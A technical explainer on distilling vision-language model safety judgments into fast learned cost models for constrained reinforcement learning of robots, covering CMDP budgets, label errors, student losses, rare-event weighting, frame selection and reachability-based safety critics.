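# Distilling vision-language safety judgments into fast robot cost models

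## What a robot cost model is and why it is distilled

A robot cost model is a learned function that takes a robot's observations, and sometimes its next action, and returns a number for how unsafe that moment is. In reinforcement learning, where a robot learns by trial and error, engineers use these numbers to discourage dangerous behaviour separately from rewarding useful work. In a simulator, the number usually comes from a contact sensor or a hand-written rule. Many household hazards trip no sensor, so researchers have turned to vision-language models (VLMs) for those hazards. VLMs are large models that take images and text and return either text or a score for how well an image and a sentence match.

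A large VLM is slow, though, and reinforcement learning needs a cost at each of several million steps. Distillation avoids this problem by having the large model, the teacher, label a limited set of images. A small network, the student, learns to reproduce those labels with less computation and then supplies the cost from then on. It is uncertain how much accuracy is lost, whether the student copies the teacher's errors or enlarges them, and what cost it returns for scenes unlike any the teacher labelled. Few studies measure any of this directly on a robot safety model. Much of the evidence comes from related cases, such as VLMs that score images without a student, learned robot rewards, and distillation in other fields.

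### Reward, cost and budget

Reinforcement learning divides a robot's activity into steps. At step $t$, the world is in a state $s_t$, which covers the robot and everything around it. The robot takes an action $a_t$, and the environment returns a reward $r_t$ for progress on the task. The policy $\pi$ is the rule for choosing actions, and training adjusts it to maximize total reward. A robot that works from a camera receives an image instead of the full state, so its input leaves out anything outside the frame.

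The cost $c_t$ is a second number produced at each step. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, set it to 1 when a step breaks a safety rule and 0 otherwise. Other methods start with a safety margin $\ell(s)$, a signed score that is positive in safe states and negative in violations. Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, turn the margin into a cost with $c(s)=\max\{-\ell(s),0\}$, which is zero in safe states and grows as the margin falls further below zero.

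The standard framework for keeping reward and cost apart is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). Its solution is the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected total cost stays within a budget $d$:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} c_t\Big]\le d$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ means the average over episodes that the policy produces. The discount $\gamma$, often 0.99, makes later steps count slightly less. Most practical methods fold the constraint into the objective:

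$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,(r_t-\lambda c_t)\Big]+\lambda d$$

The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ is a price on danger, in units of reward. A high price at the end of training means that the policy gave up a lot of reward to bring its cost down, as *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) explains. Nobody has to guess the price in advance. After each batch of episodes the algorithm compares the measured average cost $\hat J_C$ with the budget and moves $\lambda$ by a small step size $\alpha$:

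$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda+\alpha(\hat J_C-d)\big)$$

*SafeDojo* (2026), a method for training robot arms inside a learned video simulator, uses a budget of 0.2, a step size of 0.05 and 16 rollouts (recorded attempts at the task) per update. The cost of a rollout is the average over its 16 riskiest steps, so it lies between 0 and 1. If $\lambda$ is 1 and a batch has an average cost of 0.6, $\lambda$ rises to $1+0.05\times(0.6-0.2)=1.02$. If the next batch averages 0.1, which is under budget, $\lambda$ falls to 1.015. Each change is small, but fifty batches in a row at 0.6 would raise $\lambda$ from 1 to 2. In the plain objective above, a shortcut that earns 0.5 more reward and adds 0.4 cost is worth $0.5-0.4=0.1$ when $\lambda$ is 1 and $0.5-0.8=-0.3$ when $\lambda$ is 2, so by then training discourages the shortcut.

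A simpler scheme would subtract a fixed multiple of the cost from the reward. Zhang and colleagues tried several fixed multiples, and every one that met their cost limit had a lower task success rate than the adjustable multiplier. However, Tayal and Nambi stress that the constraint holds only on average, so a policy can satisfy the budget with many harmless episodes and a few terrible ones. The multiplier $\lambda$ may also oscillate during training.

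A cost model also differs from a cost critic, which estimates the sum of per-step costs still to come from a state. The cost model supplies those per-step costs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the cost critic as usually paired in this kind of training with a reward critic, a learned function that estimates the total reward still to come.

### Costs from simulator rules

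SafeVLA uses costs supplied by a simulator. Zhang and colleagues trained a vision-language-action model, a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and returns robot movements, to find and pick up objects in simulated homes. They wrote rules for five kinds of unsafe behavior: getting stuck in corners, hitting things the robot had seen earlier but could no longer see, disturbing clusters of fragile objects, knocking over precariously placed objects, and touching dangerous equipment.

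The rules use information that is not available in any real kitchen. To find precariously placed objects, the program gives every object in the scene a slight push, simulates the physics for some frames, records what moved, and restores the scene. The corner rule counts reachable and unreachable map points around the robot. Dangerous equipment is defined by a written list that includes a handsaw and a grenade.

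The team set the cost budget at about 2.32 per episode, which is 20% of the 11.5982 at which FLaRe, an earlier training method that optimises only the task, had settled. On the object-finding task, the constrained policy averaged a cost of 1.854 per episode against 12.356 for FLaRe, and it succeeded slightly more often (86.5% of the time against 82.2%). So constrained training works well when the cost signal is right, which here means only that it follows the same rules as the test. The same five rules generated both the training costs and the test scores, so neither would reflect a danger that the rules leave out.

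### Hazards that no sensor registers

A robot arm can carry a knife past a child, or a full cup over an open laptop, without a contact sensor registering anything. *Foundation-Model-Guided Topology-Aware Semantic Risk Fields for Manipulation* (2026) uses the cup and laptop to show that a path can satisfy every collision constraint even though a spill would ruin the laptop.

In *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) distinguish physical safety from semantic safety. Physical safety means staying out of a known set of bad physical states, while semantic safety depends on what the objects are and what people do with them. Their examples of semantic mistakes include handing an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old, leaving a blanket on a space heater and serving peanuts to someone with an allergy. They treat the two kinds of safety as ends of a spectrum because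 semantic mistakes have physical consequences, often after a delay.

Someone could write a simulator rule for any one of these, but Sinha and colleagues consider the full list impossible to complete, and each rule has exceptions. For example, a rule against carrying things over a laptop would forbid carrying a dry sponge over it, which *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes as safe. *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* (2026) gives another exception, a cup of water carried over the laptop with a shelf in between. The same paper notes that some hazards don't depend on the path, such as taking a metal cup to the microwave, which is a bad idea by any route.

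Even where a sensor exists, it may fire too late to give much of a learning signal. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) notes that the cost in common driving benchmarks stays at zero until impact, so a car heading for a barrier gets no direct warning. A cost critic can assign some of the cost to earlier steps, but only after the crash has happened in training.

The case for using a VLM as the source of costs is that it has learned from a great deal of text and imagery about cups, laptops, knives and children, and it accepts a camera frame as input. Brunke and colleagues instead query a language model about the objects in a scene and turn its answers into forbidden regions of space. For a cup of water and a laptop, the answers are to stay out of the space above the laptop, approach it with caution and keep the cup upright. The robot then needs no further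 queries while it moves, but this method requires a three-dimensional map with every object correctly named, whereas scoring each image requires only the image.

However, the experiments are simpler than the motivating examples. Most of the prompts in ShieldVLA concern how near an obstacle is and whether the robot is moving toward it, which a simulator could measure. Only its household tasks involve fragile or dangerous objects, using categories from SafeVLA.

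### The price of a query at every step

Tayal and Nambi report that their teacher, an open model with 8 billion parameters running on eight GPUs, scored 25,600 frames from a small wheeled robot in about 26 minutes. That is roughly 16 frames a second. At this rate, labelling 10 million training steps would take about seven days, not counting time for the simulator or the policy updates.

Most of their actual training runs were longer than that. The last column below applies the same labelling rate to each of their five tasks. These estimates are rough because image sizes differ between tasks and the household robot has two cameras.

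| Task in ShieldVLA | Training steps | Reported training time | Labelling every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubins-VL (simple car, seen from above) | 2 million | 0.5 hours | 1.4 days |
| TurtleBot-Nav (wheeled robot) | 12 million | 8 hours | 8.5 days |
| Franka-Reach (robot arm) | 15 million | 24 hours | 10.6 days |
| Safety-CHORES Nav (household navigation) | 15 million | 50 hours | 10.6 days |
| Safety-CHORES Fetch (household fetching) | 25 million | 85 hours | 17.6 days |

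The wheeled robot's training covers about 417 steps a second, about 25 times as fast as the teacher can label them. The simulator for the household tasks is much slower, so training there is only five times as fast as the teacher. Querying the teacher during training would also mean repeating all the labelling for every new random seed or changed setting, and Tayal and Nambi trained each task with three seeds. Labelling a fixed dataset takes 26 minutes and only has to be done once.

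There are other ways to shorten the seven days. Eight times as many GPUs would bring the time under one day if the work divides evenly. A smaller teacher saves less time than its size suggests, since the 2-billion-parameter version of the same model still took about 20 minutes for the same frames. Another option is to query less often. On two of their three groups of environments, Tetteh and Fleming run CLIP, a much lighter model that scores how well an image matches a sentence, on every fourth step and reuse the last score in between. That would reduce the seven days to under two, but the reused scores would be out of date, and a collision can develop within a few steps.

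A physical robot has to wait for each answer, so latency matters as well as throughput. When Tayal and Nambi re-scored a small set of images with the same 8-billion-parameter model, each image took about two seconds. Their robot arm acts 50 times a second, so it would act about 100 times before getting one verdict.

### The general recipe

Published methods differ in detail, but a distilled cost model goes through six stages.

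1. Collect rollouts. The developers run an existing policy and save what the camera records. For the wheeled robot, Tayal and Nambi ran 256 episodes of 100 steps with a policy trained by imitation. Recorded data can serve as well: *VLM-SAFE* (2025), a method for autonomous driving, starts from driving logs, so nobody has to drive dangerously to gather them.

2. Choose frames. Neighbouring frames look almost alike, and unsafe ones may be rare. In their household case study Tayal and Nambi kept every second frame, which left 9,344 from 200 episodes. The chosen frames fix the labelled distribution, meaning the range of scenes, views and behaviours that the teacher's labels cover.

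3. Prompt the teacher. The prompt may request one overall danger rating, or it may contain a rubric, a set of narrow questions with described score levels, such as how close the nearest obstacle is on a scale from 0 to 1.

4. Parse and calibrate the scores. The teacher returns text, so a program has to extract the numbers, and a strict reply format helps. Calibration then adjusts the raw scores to match observed rates of unsafe outcomes, because a raw 0.7 has no fixed meaning. This stage needs some ground truth, though it can be as thin as one bit per episode recording whether anything unsafe happened.

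5. Train the student. A compact image network learns to map each frame, and sometimes the action as well, to the teacher's calibrated score. Some methods, ShieldVLA among them, train a critic of future violations on the scores in place of a frame-by-frame student.

6. Use the student's output in training. It takes the place of $c_t$ in the CMDP, and the policy and the multiplier update as before.

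The last two stages don't depend on a VLM. *SafeDojo* has a small network of this kind that predicts the probability of contact with an obstacle at each step, but its labels come from a simulator's contact records for 750 trajectories with collisions and 750 without. It is a learned cost model whose labels are very reliable but cover only one kind of danger. Labels from a VLM cover a wider range of dangers but are less reliable.

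### Where error enters

Write $c^*$ for the true cost of a state, $c_T$ for the teacher's label and $\hat c$ for the student's output. Averaged over the states that the current policy visits, the student's total error obeys

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\,|\hat c-c^*|\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\,|c_T-c^*|\;+\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\,|\hat c-c_T|$$

The first term on the right is the teacher's own error. If a laptop is half hidden behind a cereal box and the teacher rates the frame as safe, a student that copies the teacher perfectly will also return "safe". More frames labelled by the same teacher will not fix a mistake the teacher makes consistently. The second term is the student's error in reproducing the teacher's labels. The teacher may correctly label a frame with a cup over a laptop, while the small network, which was trained on few images of laptops, mistakes the laptop for a tray. More labels or a larger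 student can reduce this second error. The formula has an inequality sign because the two errors can partly cancel.

The third source of error is the dependence on the policy, marked by the subscript $\pi$. Training reduces the student's misfit over the labelled distribution, which came from an earlier policy. As the robot learns, it goes to other places, holds objects at other angles and moves faster, and a low misfit on the old frames does not guarantee a low misfit on the new ones. Tayal and Nambi acknowledge a version of each problem in their own system, where the VLM's scores add a second error to the critic's, and the critic can learn the boundary of safety only in regions that the policy visits.

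The drift need not be random, either. Training favours whatever earns reward at a low reported cost, so it pushes the policy toward regions where the student underestimates danger. The multiplier does not prevent this, because its update also uses the reported cost. Under the *SafeDojo* settings, if the policy moves into a region where the true average cost is 0.6 but the student returns 0.15, the multiplier falls from 1 to 0.9975 when it should rise to 1.02. The penalty weakens even though the policy's true cost is three times its budget.

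## Training a small network to predict the VLM's score for each frame

The most direct student is a regression network. It takes the observation $o_i$ from one labelled frame and returns a number $\hat c_\theta(o_i)$. Training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to bring that number close to the teacher's label $y_i$:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_i w_i\, L\big(\hat c_\theta(o_i),\, y_i\big)$$

The loss $L$ measures the mismatch between the student's prediction and the teacher's label, and the factors $w_i$ let developers count some frames more heavily than others. Developers still have to choose the student's inputs, the kind of label the teacher gives, the loss and which frames to label.

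Few published safety systems follow this design closely. *VLM-SAFE*, the driving method, trains a student on a VLM's frame-by-frame scores but doesn't use the student's output as the cost in its constraint. *SafeDojo* uses a small network's output as the cost, but the network's training labels come from a simulator. Most related systems from 2025 and 2026 learn a reward, rather than a cost, from VLM labels.

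### VLM-SAFE's driving scores

VLM-SAFE uses recordings of well-trained agents driving in a simulator. For each recorded moment, an 8-billion-parameter VLM from the Qwen family receives the front camera image and the car's speed. It is prompted to give a score between 0 and 1, where 1 is safest, so a higher score corresponds to a lower cost.

The prompt anchors the scale with examples. An empty highway scores 1.0, typical city traffic 0.7, and a pedestrian near the curb 0.5. A red light or another car less than 10 metres ahead scores 0.3, a pedestrian in the car's own lane 0.2, and an imminent crash between 0 and 0.1. The teacher has to interpolate between these examples and write out its reasoning before the number. The number becomes the label, and the developers keep the reasoning for debugging.

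The teacher must first check whether a car, wall or large truck less than 2 metres away blocks the view. If so, the score is 0.05 and the analysis stops. This is a cautious rule for a camera that can't see past the obstacle, but it would also give 0.05 to a car that is only waiting behind a truck.

Anchors make scores from different frames easier to compare, but these anchors mix danger with other things. The red-light anchor has no exception for a car that has already stopped, and visible buildings or trees alone lower an open road's score from 1.0 to 0.9. A student that copies the labels well will therefore learn something like how demanding the scene is, which only partly overlaps with danger.

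The developers also found that the raw score could stay high in the worst frames, where a collision was about to happen or already had. Some of these were rear-end collisions caused by another vehicle, which a front camera can't show. They corrected the labels with the simulator's own risk measure $c_t$. Whenever it exceeds 0.9, they cap the label:

$$\alpha_t=\min(\alpha_t^{\text{vlm}},\,0.4)$$

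The cap is quite lenient. The paper describes 0.4 as the "danger" level, but in the prompt 0.4 stands for a yellow light or a lead car slowing quickly, and danger is 0.2. A crash frame can therefore get the same label as a yellow light. The correction also needs a simulator or some other record of what happened, so it isn't available for hazards that only the VLM can recognise.

The student is one part of a world model, a network that learns to predict what will happen next and can then generate imagined futures. VLM-SAFE uses an existing design called DreamerV3. An encoder compresses each observation into a latent state, written $(h,z)$, and several small output networks, or heads, read that state. They predict the image, the reward, the cost, whether the episode continues, and the safety score. The safety head adds this term to the world model's loss:

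$$L_{\text{safety}}=-\ln p_\theta(\alpha_t\mid h_t,z_t)$$

The head's loss term is small when the head assigns high probability to the teacher's label. For a normal distribution of fixed width, minimising this term is the same as minimising squared error. The term has the same weight, 1.0, as the image, reward and cost terms. After training, the world model predicts 16 steps ahead and the head scores every predicted step, so policy training needs no further calls to the teacher.

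### Different inputs for teacher and student

The teacher received a front camera image and a speed, while the student receives a bird's-eye image of 128 by 128 pixels, on which the simulator draws the planned route and the intentions of nearby vehicles. The student's input may therefore lack some of the information that determined the label. In one published example, the teacher gave a foggy mountain road a score of 0.65 partly because of the fog, which a map-like overhead drawing is unlikely to show. If two frames look identical from above but have labels of 0.9 and 0.3, a student trained with a squared-error loss minimizes its error by predicting 0.6 for both.

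The student's top-down view also shows hazards that the teacher's front camera misses, such as a car closing in from behind. The student's input therefore contains the information needed to predict a rear-end collision, but the teacher's labels don't reflect it, except in the few frames where the cap applied.

It can still make sense to give the student different inputs from the teacher. The overhead view is compact and easy for a world model to predict. But if a student using it disagrees with its teacher, a larger network may not help, because the information it needs is not in the image.

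### A gate on reward, with a separate cost

VLM-SAFE's policy learns by imitating recorded actions, with more weight on actions that led to more reward. The student's score $\alpha(s)$ scales that weight:

$$\tilde w=\big(\epsilon+(1-\epsilon)\,\alpha(s)\big)\,\exp\!\big(\beta A^r(s,a)\big)$$

The reward advantage $A^r(s,a)$ is how much more reward action $a$ is expected to bring than the average action in state $s$. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the advantage counts, and $\epsilon$ keeps the factor in front above zero. If $\epsilon$ is 0.1, for example, that factor is 0.91 for a state with a score of 0.9 and 0.28 for a state with a score of 0.2, so reward has about a third as much influence on learning in the dangerous state as in the safer one.

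However, the factor is the same for every action in a given state, and the developers prove that the gate therefore preserves the order of the actions' weights. If a pedestrian steps into the lane and accelerating has a higher reward advantage than braking, accelerating still gets the larger weight. The VLM's score makes the policy learn less from reward in that state, but it does not indicate which action is safer.

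That information has to come from the cost, which the developers built by hand from collision risk, time to collision, distance to other vehicles and departure from the lane. A separate head of the world model learns to predict this cost, and the constraint limits it to 10. Tetteh and Fleming, who use VLM scores without training a student network, likewise define the constraint with the environment's cost, and they add the average VLM score to the multiplier's update.

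Using the hand-built cost alongside the student's score limits the damage from a bad label. If the student wrongly scores a state as safe, reward has too much influence there, but the hand-built cost still penalises a near miss. VLM-SAFE reports a lower average cost with the VLM's guidance than without it in all six groups of driving tasks, but because the hand-built cost was also in use, its results don't show what would happen if the student's output were the only cost.

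### A well-documented student outside safety

Safety papers tend to say little about the distillation step. *ROBOALIGN-R1* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes it much more fully. Its models score the quality of generated robot videos, not safety, but the engineering problem is the same because the large model is also too slow to query throughout training.

Wu and colleagues' teacher is an 8-billion-parameter VLM. Unlike VLM-SAFE's teacher, it was fine-tuned for the task, on 10,000 annotated pairs of videos and instructions. It gives six scores: instruction following (0 to 3), manipulation success (0 to 2), consistency between action and outcome (0 to 1), smoothness over time (0 to 1), realistic contact (0 to 1) and obedience to physics (0 to 2). Before training the student, they divide each score by its maximum so that instruction following doesn't dominate just because its scale is larger.

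The student has 98 million parameters. It takes eight frames from the video and passes each through an image network that already had general-purpose training. The first eight of that network's twelve layers stay fixed, and the last four adapt to the new task. The student averages the results over the eight frames, adds an encoding of the instruction, and produces six numbers between 0 and 1. For teacher scores $\tilde s_k$ and student scores $\hat s_k$, the loss is:

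$$L=\sum_{k=1}^{6}\lambda_k\,H(\hat s_k-\tilde s_k),\qquad H(e)=\begin{cases}\tfrac12 e^2 & |e|\le 0.5\\[2pt] 0.5\,(|e|-0.25) & |e|>0.5\end{cases}$$

The function $H$ is the Huber loss, which is quadratic for errors up to 0.5 and linear beyond that, so a few badly wrong labels can't dominate training. The weights $\lambda_k$ compensate for some scores being noisier than others. The training set combines the annotated videos with new ones scored by the teacher. During policy training, the teacher periodically scores fresh videos to update the student.

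Two of these choices would need to be reconsidered for a cost model. Averaging over frames suits the overall quality of a video, but it would dilute a hazard that lasts for one frame out of eight. Wu and colleagues also keep the version of the student whose scores correlate best with the teacher's on held-out videos, but correlation ignores scale. A student that always returned half the teacher's cost would have a perfect correlation, and a policy trained on it could incur twice its budget as measured by the teacher's costs.

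### A cost head that takes the planned action

*SafeDojo* uses a cost network of about 1 million parameters alongside a 14-billion-parameter video world model and a 7-billion-parameter policy. The cost network handles two details that a distilled student must also get right, though it is not itself distilled from a VLM.

The first is the input. The network receives the world model's latent state together with the next eight actions the robot plans to take. It returns eight numbers, the probabilities of contact at each of those steps. Its loss is binary cross-entropy:

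$$L=-\frac{1}{\sum_h m_h}\sum_{h=1}^{8} m_h\big[y_h\ln\hat c_h+(1-y_h)\ln(1-\hat c_h)\big]$$

The label $y_h$ is 1 for contact and 0 otherwise, and the mask $m_h$ removes steps that have no valid label.

When a gripper is two centimetres from a wine glass, retreating is harmless, but swinging sideways will knock the glass over. A network that receives only the frame has to give both plans the same cost when the robot is choosing between them. It can assign a high cost once the glass has broken, and a cost critic can learn to trace that cost back to the earlier action. A VLM teacher that scores a still image can't see the plan either. One remedy is to pair each frame and action with the teacher's score for a later frame, so that the student learns to predict where the action leads.

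In a test on a single task, the robot completed the task without a collision in 48% of attempts with the default input of current state and planned actions. The rate was 36% with the world model's predicted future states instead, and 50% with all of these inputs combined. The test changed the inputs for the reward as well as the cost, and it did not include the current state without actions, so it supports the choice of default input only indirectly.

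The developers split the data by whole episodes and held out 20% of them for validation. Had they split individual frames at random, about 96% of the validation frames would have had an immediate neighbour in the training set, since the chance that both neighbours also fall into the 20% is only 4%. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the network could have scored well on validation by memorising the training frames. Splitting a distilled student's data by frame would likewise make the student appear to match its teacher more closely than it does on new episodes.

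On held-out data, SafeDojo's cost head had an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.97 across four groups of tasks. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe example gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen safe one, so random guessing would score 0.5. These are strong results for such a small network, though the developers note that their labels don't record how hard the contact was or how close the near misses were.

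### Where the labels shape the network

The three students also differ in how much of the network the safety labels can change. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) compares safety filters (learned checks that block unsafe actions) on this point. Developers can attach a classifier to a finished world model, add the safety labels to the world model's training, or train a separate encoder on the labels alone.

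SafeDojo's head reads stored latent states, so its labels never alter the features it receives. This takes little compute, but a world model learns to predict the next latent state and may discard details that matter only for safety. If the encoding doesn't distinguish a knife from a spoon, no head can recover the difference. VLM-SAFE adds the labels to the world model's training, which trains the encoder to keep such details. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) does the same with safe and unsafe labels. Wu and colleagues' student network has its own image encoder, which doesn't have to serve other training goals but makes the network larger.

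### Hard labels, soft scores and comparisons

A hard label marks an image only as "safe" or "unsafe", while a soft score such as 0.35 can express degrees in between. A comparison identifies which of two images is riskier.

Hard labels are the easiest to define precisely. To test VLMs as judges of robot failures, *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) counts a moment as a failure if the robot, or anything it holds or moves, touches an object it should avoid, or if that object topples. The usual loss is the cross-entropy that SafeDojo uses. An alternative is the hinge loss, which suits a safety margin $\ell$ that is positive in safe states:

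$$L=\max(0,\ \delta-\ell(o^{+}))+\max(0,\ \delta+\ell(o^{-}))$$

The training loss pushes the scores of safe frames $o^{+}$ above $\delta$ and those of unsafe frames $o^{-}$ below $-\delta$. It doesn't rank frames that are already past these thresholds, so the size of the margin may be a poor measure of how dangerous a state is. *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (2025) adds a penalty that keeps the slope of the score near a chosen value between failure and non-failure examples, which makes the score change more gradually there.

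Soft scores preserve differences that hard labels lose, such as the difference between a cup near a laptop and a cup tilting over it. They can also suggest more precision than the teacher has, because it may score one frame 0.35 and a nearly identical one 0.5. What the student learns from such inconsistent scores depends heavily on how the loss treats disagreement. The table below shows the output that minimises each loss for a set of frames that the student cannot tell apart, some labelled 1 (unsafe) and the rest 0.

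| Loss | 10% of labels unsafe | 40% of labels unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Squared error | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Huber, threshold 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| Absolute error | 0 | 0 |
| Hinge | "safe" | "safe" |

Training with cross-entropy or squared error teaches the network to predict the average label for similar frames, which is what a constraint on expected cost needs. Absolute error teaches it to predict the majority label, which makes it resistant to noise. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) describes absolute error as better suited to noisy VLM labels when learning a reward. This resistance helps if 10% of the labels are random mistakes. But if the VLM correctly recognises a partly hidden knife in 40% of similar frames and misses it in the rest, the network learns to ignore the knife in all of them. The Huber loss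 lies between squared and absolute error. When 10% of similar frames are labelled unsafe, it understates the average by nearly half, but with soft scores that differ by less than 0.5, it behaves like squared error and gives the average.

Comparisons avoid the need for a consistent scale. The standard approach, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the difference between two costs into a probability that frame $i$ is the riskier one:

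$$P(i\succ j)=\frac{e^{\hat c_i}}{e^{\hat c_i}+e^{\hat c_j}}$$

Training then applies cross-entropy to the teacher's choices. *VARP* (2025) uses this formula for rewards, and compares stretches of behavior by their summed reward. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri and Kawada, 2026) also learns rewards, but has the VLM rank several images at once. A ranking of four images contains six comparisons, so one query yields more information than a pairwise query.

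Comparisons have a serious drawback for learning a cost because they don't determine its zero point. The formula depends only on differences, so costs of 0.1 and 0.6 fit the data exactly as well as costs of 5.1 and 5.6. Adding a constant to a reward at every step of a fixed-length task leaves the best policy unchanged, but a cost budget of 0.2 is meaningless if the zero point is arbitrary. Developers would have to fix the scale with some frames whose true cost they know. Comparing two harmless frames is also of little use, and only half of the 500 test pairs in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* contain one failure and one non-failure.

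Some methods need only a ranking of the options. *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields* (2025) learns a risk model from human videos, with a VLM supplying prior knowledge, and uses it to choose a shelf for a cup. The model ranks the shelf with the laptop as riskiest and one without electronics as safest, which is enough to make the choice without a cost limit. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) trains the policy directly on the VLM's preferences, without an intermediate network. This removes one source of error but leaves no cost to compare against a limit.

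### One label for many steps

Labelling a stretch of behavior instead of each frame saves queries. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) shows how to learn a cost function from such labels, and predates the use of VLMs to provide them. In its method, RLSF, a person or program reviews an episode and marks each segment as unsafe if anything unsafe happened in it. The method uses yes-or-no labels because earlier research had found people less consistent when they give numbers.

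If $p_t$ is the predicted probability that step $t$ is safe, the probability that a whole segment is safe is the product of all the $p_t$. Over 1,000 steps, even 0.99 per step gives a product of about 0.00004, and training on such tiny numbers is unstable. RLSF therefore copies the segment's label to every step inside it and trains an ordinary classifier with cross-entropy. For a step that appears with frequency $d_g$ in safe segments and $d_b$ in unsafe ones, the best prediction is:

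$$p^{\text{safe}}=\frac{d_g}{d_g+d_b}$$

The learned cost of a state is 1 when the estimated probability that it came from a safe segment is below one half. Suppose a robot passes through a doorway in 20 safe segments and 30 unsafe ones. The doorway gets a probability of 0.4 and therefore a cost of 1, even though the crashes happened further on. With correct labels and enough data, the learned cost can exceed the true cost but never falls below it. This no longer holds if the VLM misses hazards, because unsafe steps then appear in segments labelled safe.

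Shorter segments reduce the false alarms but need more labels. Chirra and colleagues labelled single steps in tasks with small obstacles, where contact was brief, and whole episodes in most of the simpler tasks. In 7 of 11 benchmark environments, RLSF came within about 80% of the performance of the best run with the true cost. A script generated all the feedback from the true cost, so the feedback had none of the mistakes a person or a VLM would make.

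They also trained a four-legged robot using a cost model learned from a much simpler robot, which can only turn and move forward or back. For this transfer, they left the robot's own speed and acceleration out of the model's inputs. On a task with a cost limit of 40, the four-legged robot's average cost was 37.3 when trained with the transferred model and 40.9 when trained with the true cost, though its reward was somewhat lower with the transferred model.

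### Rare unsafe frames

Most frames from a competent robot are safe, so a student can get a low average error by predicting a low cost for every frame. If 2% of frames have a cost of 0.9 and the rest have 0.1, a student that always returns 0.1 has an average absolute error of 0.016. VLM-SAFE is exposed to this problem because its expert drivers rarely crashed.

SafeDojo balanced its data with equal numbers of episodes with and without a collision. Even then, most steps in a collision episode involve no contact. In tests of the starting policy on four tasks from one group, contact occurred in about 1% to 20% of all steps, depending on the task. Task success is also rare, but for the network that recognises it, SafeDojo instead multiplied the loss on successful frames by the ratio of unsuccessful to successful frames. With 95 unsuccessful frames for every 5 successful ones, each successful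 frame would count 19 times as much as an unsuccessful one.

Both remedies help a network detect rare events but inflate its predicted probabilities. Suppose half of the training frames are unsafe, but only 2% of frames are unsafe in actual use. If a well-fitted network returns 0.8, the odds are 4 to 1 at the training frequency. Adjusting for the real frequency reduces them to about 0.08 to 1, or a probability of 7.5%. A constraint that used the raw 0.8 would make the policy far too cautious. AUROC can't be used to find this error, because correcting the probabilities leaves the order of the frames unchanged.

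### Which frames to label

SafeDojo could balance its data because its simulator recorded which episodes contained contact. With a VLM teacher, nobody knows which frames are unsafe until the VLM has labelled them. If 2% of frames were unsafe, a random sample of 9,344 frames, the size of ShieldVLA's household dataset, would contain about 187 unsafe ones, and many of those might be neighbouring frames from the same few incidents.

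RLSF selects episodes by novelty. It converts each state into a short binary code that similar states tend to share, and counts how often the evaluator has labelled each code. An episode goes to the evaluator only if it contains enough states with a count of zero, so labelling tapers off as the robot's behavior stabilizes. Chirra and colleagues compared this method with choosing episodes at random and choosing those where the cost model was least certain. Novelty worked best, using about 1,950 queries against a budget of 2,000 for the alternatives. Uncertainty beat random choice, but it can miss unfamiliar states because the cost model can be confidently wrong about them.

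Their states were lists of positions, speeds and sensor readings. Camera frames would be harder, because a change in lighting alters nearly every pixel and makes a familiar kitchen look new. Hashing the features of an image network would help, but a count based on overall similarity can miss small differences that matter for safety. A frame with a knife in the gripper looks much like a hundred earlier frames with a spoon, so it may never reach the teacher.

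## Training a critic to predict future violations from VLM scores

A student trained frame by frame rates only what an image shows, so it can correctly return a low cost when an accident is already unavoidable. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a robot arm that lifts an open bag of Skittles by its closed end. Once the arm has yanked the bag upward, the sweets will spill whatever it does next, but for a moment they are all still inside. A safety critic should return a bad value for that moment, because it predicts what will follow. ShieldVLA trains a critic of this kind on VLM scores.

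### The worst moment still to come

The idea comes from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method in control theory. An engineer first defines the failure set, the states that count as violations. The method then finds every other state from which the robot will end up in that set whatever it does. Together, these states and the failure set form a larger unsafe set. A car doing 100 km/h ten metres from a wide wall is in the unsafe set, even though it hasn't hit anything yet.

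The calculation starts from the signed safety margin $\ell(s)$. The value of a state is the worst margin the robot will pass through if it follows the best policy for staying safe:

$$V(s)=\max_{\pi}\ \min_{t\ge 0}\ \ell(s_t)$$

Nothing is added up here. A path with margins of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.6 has a value of 0.1, and a negative value means that every policy leads to a violation. The worst margin from now on is either the present one or the worst one after the next step, so the value also obeys a one-step equation, in which $s'$ is the state that follows action $a$:

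$$V(s)=\min\Big\{\ell(s),\ \max_{a}V(s')\Big\}$$

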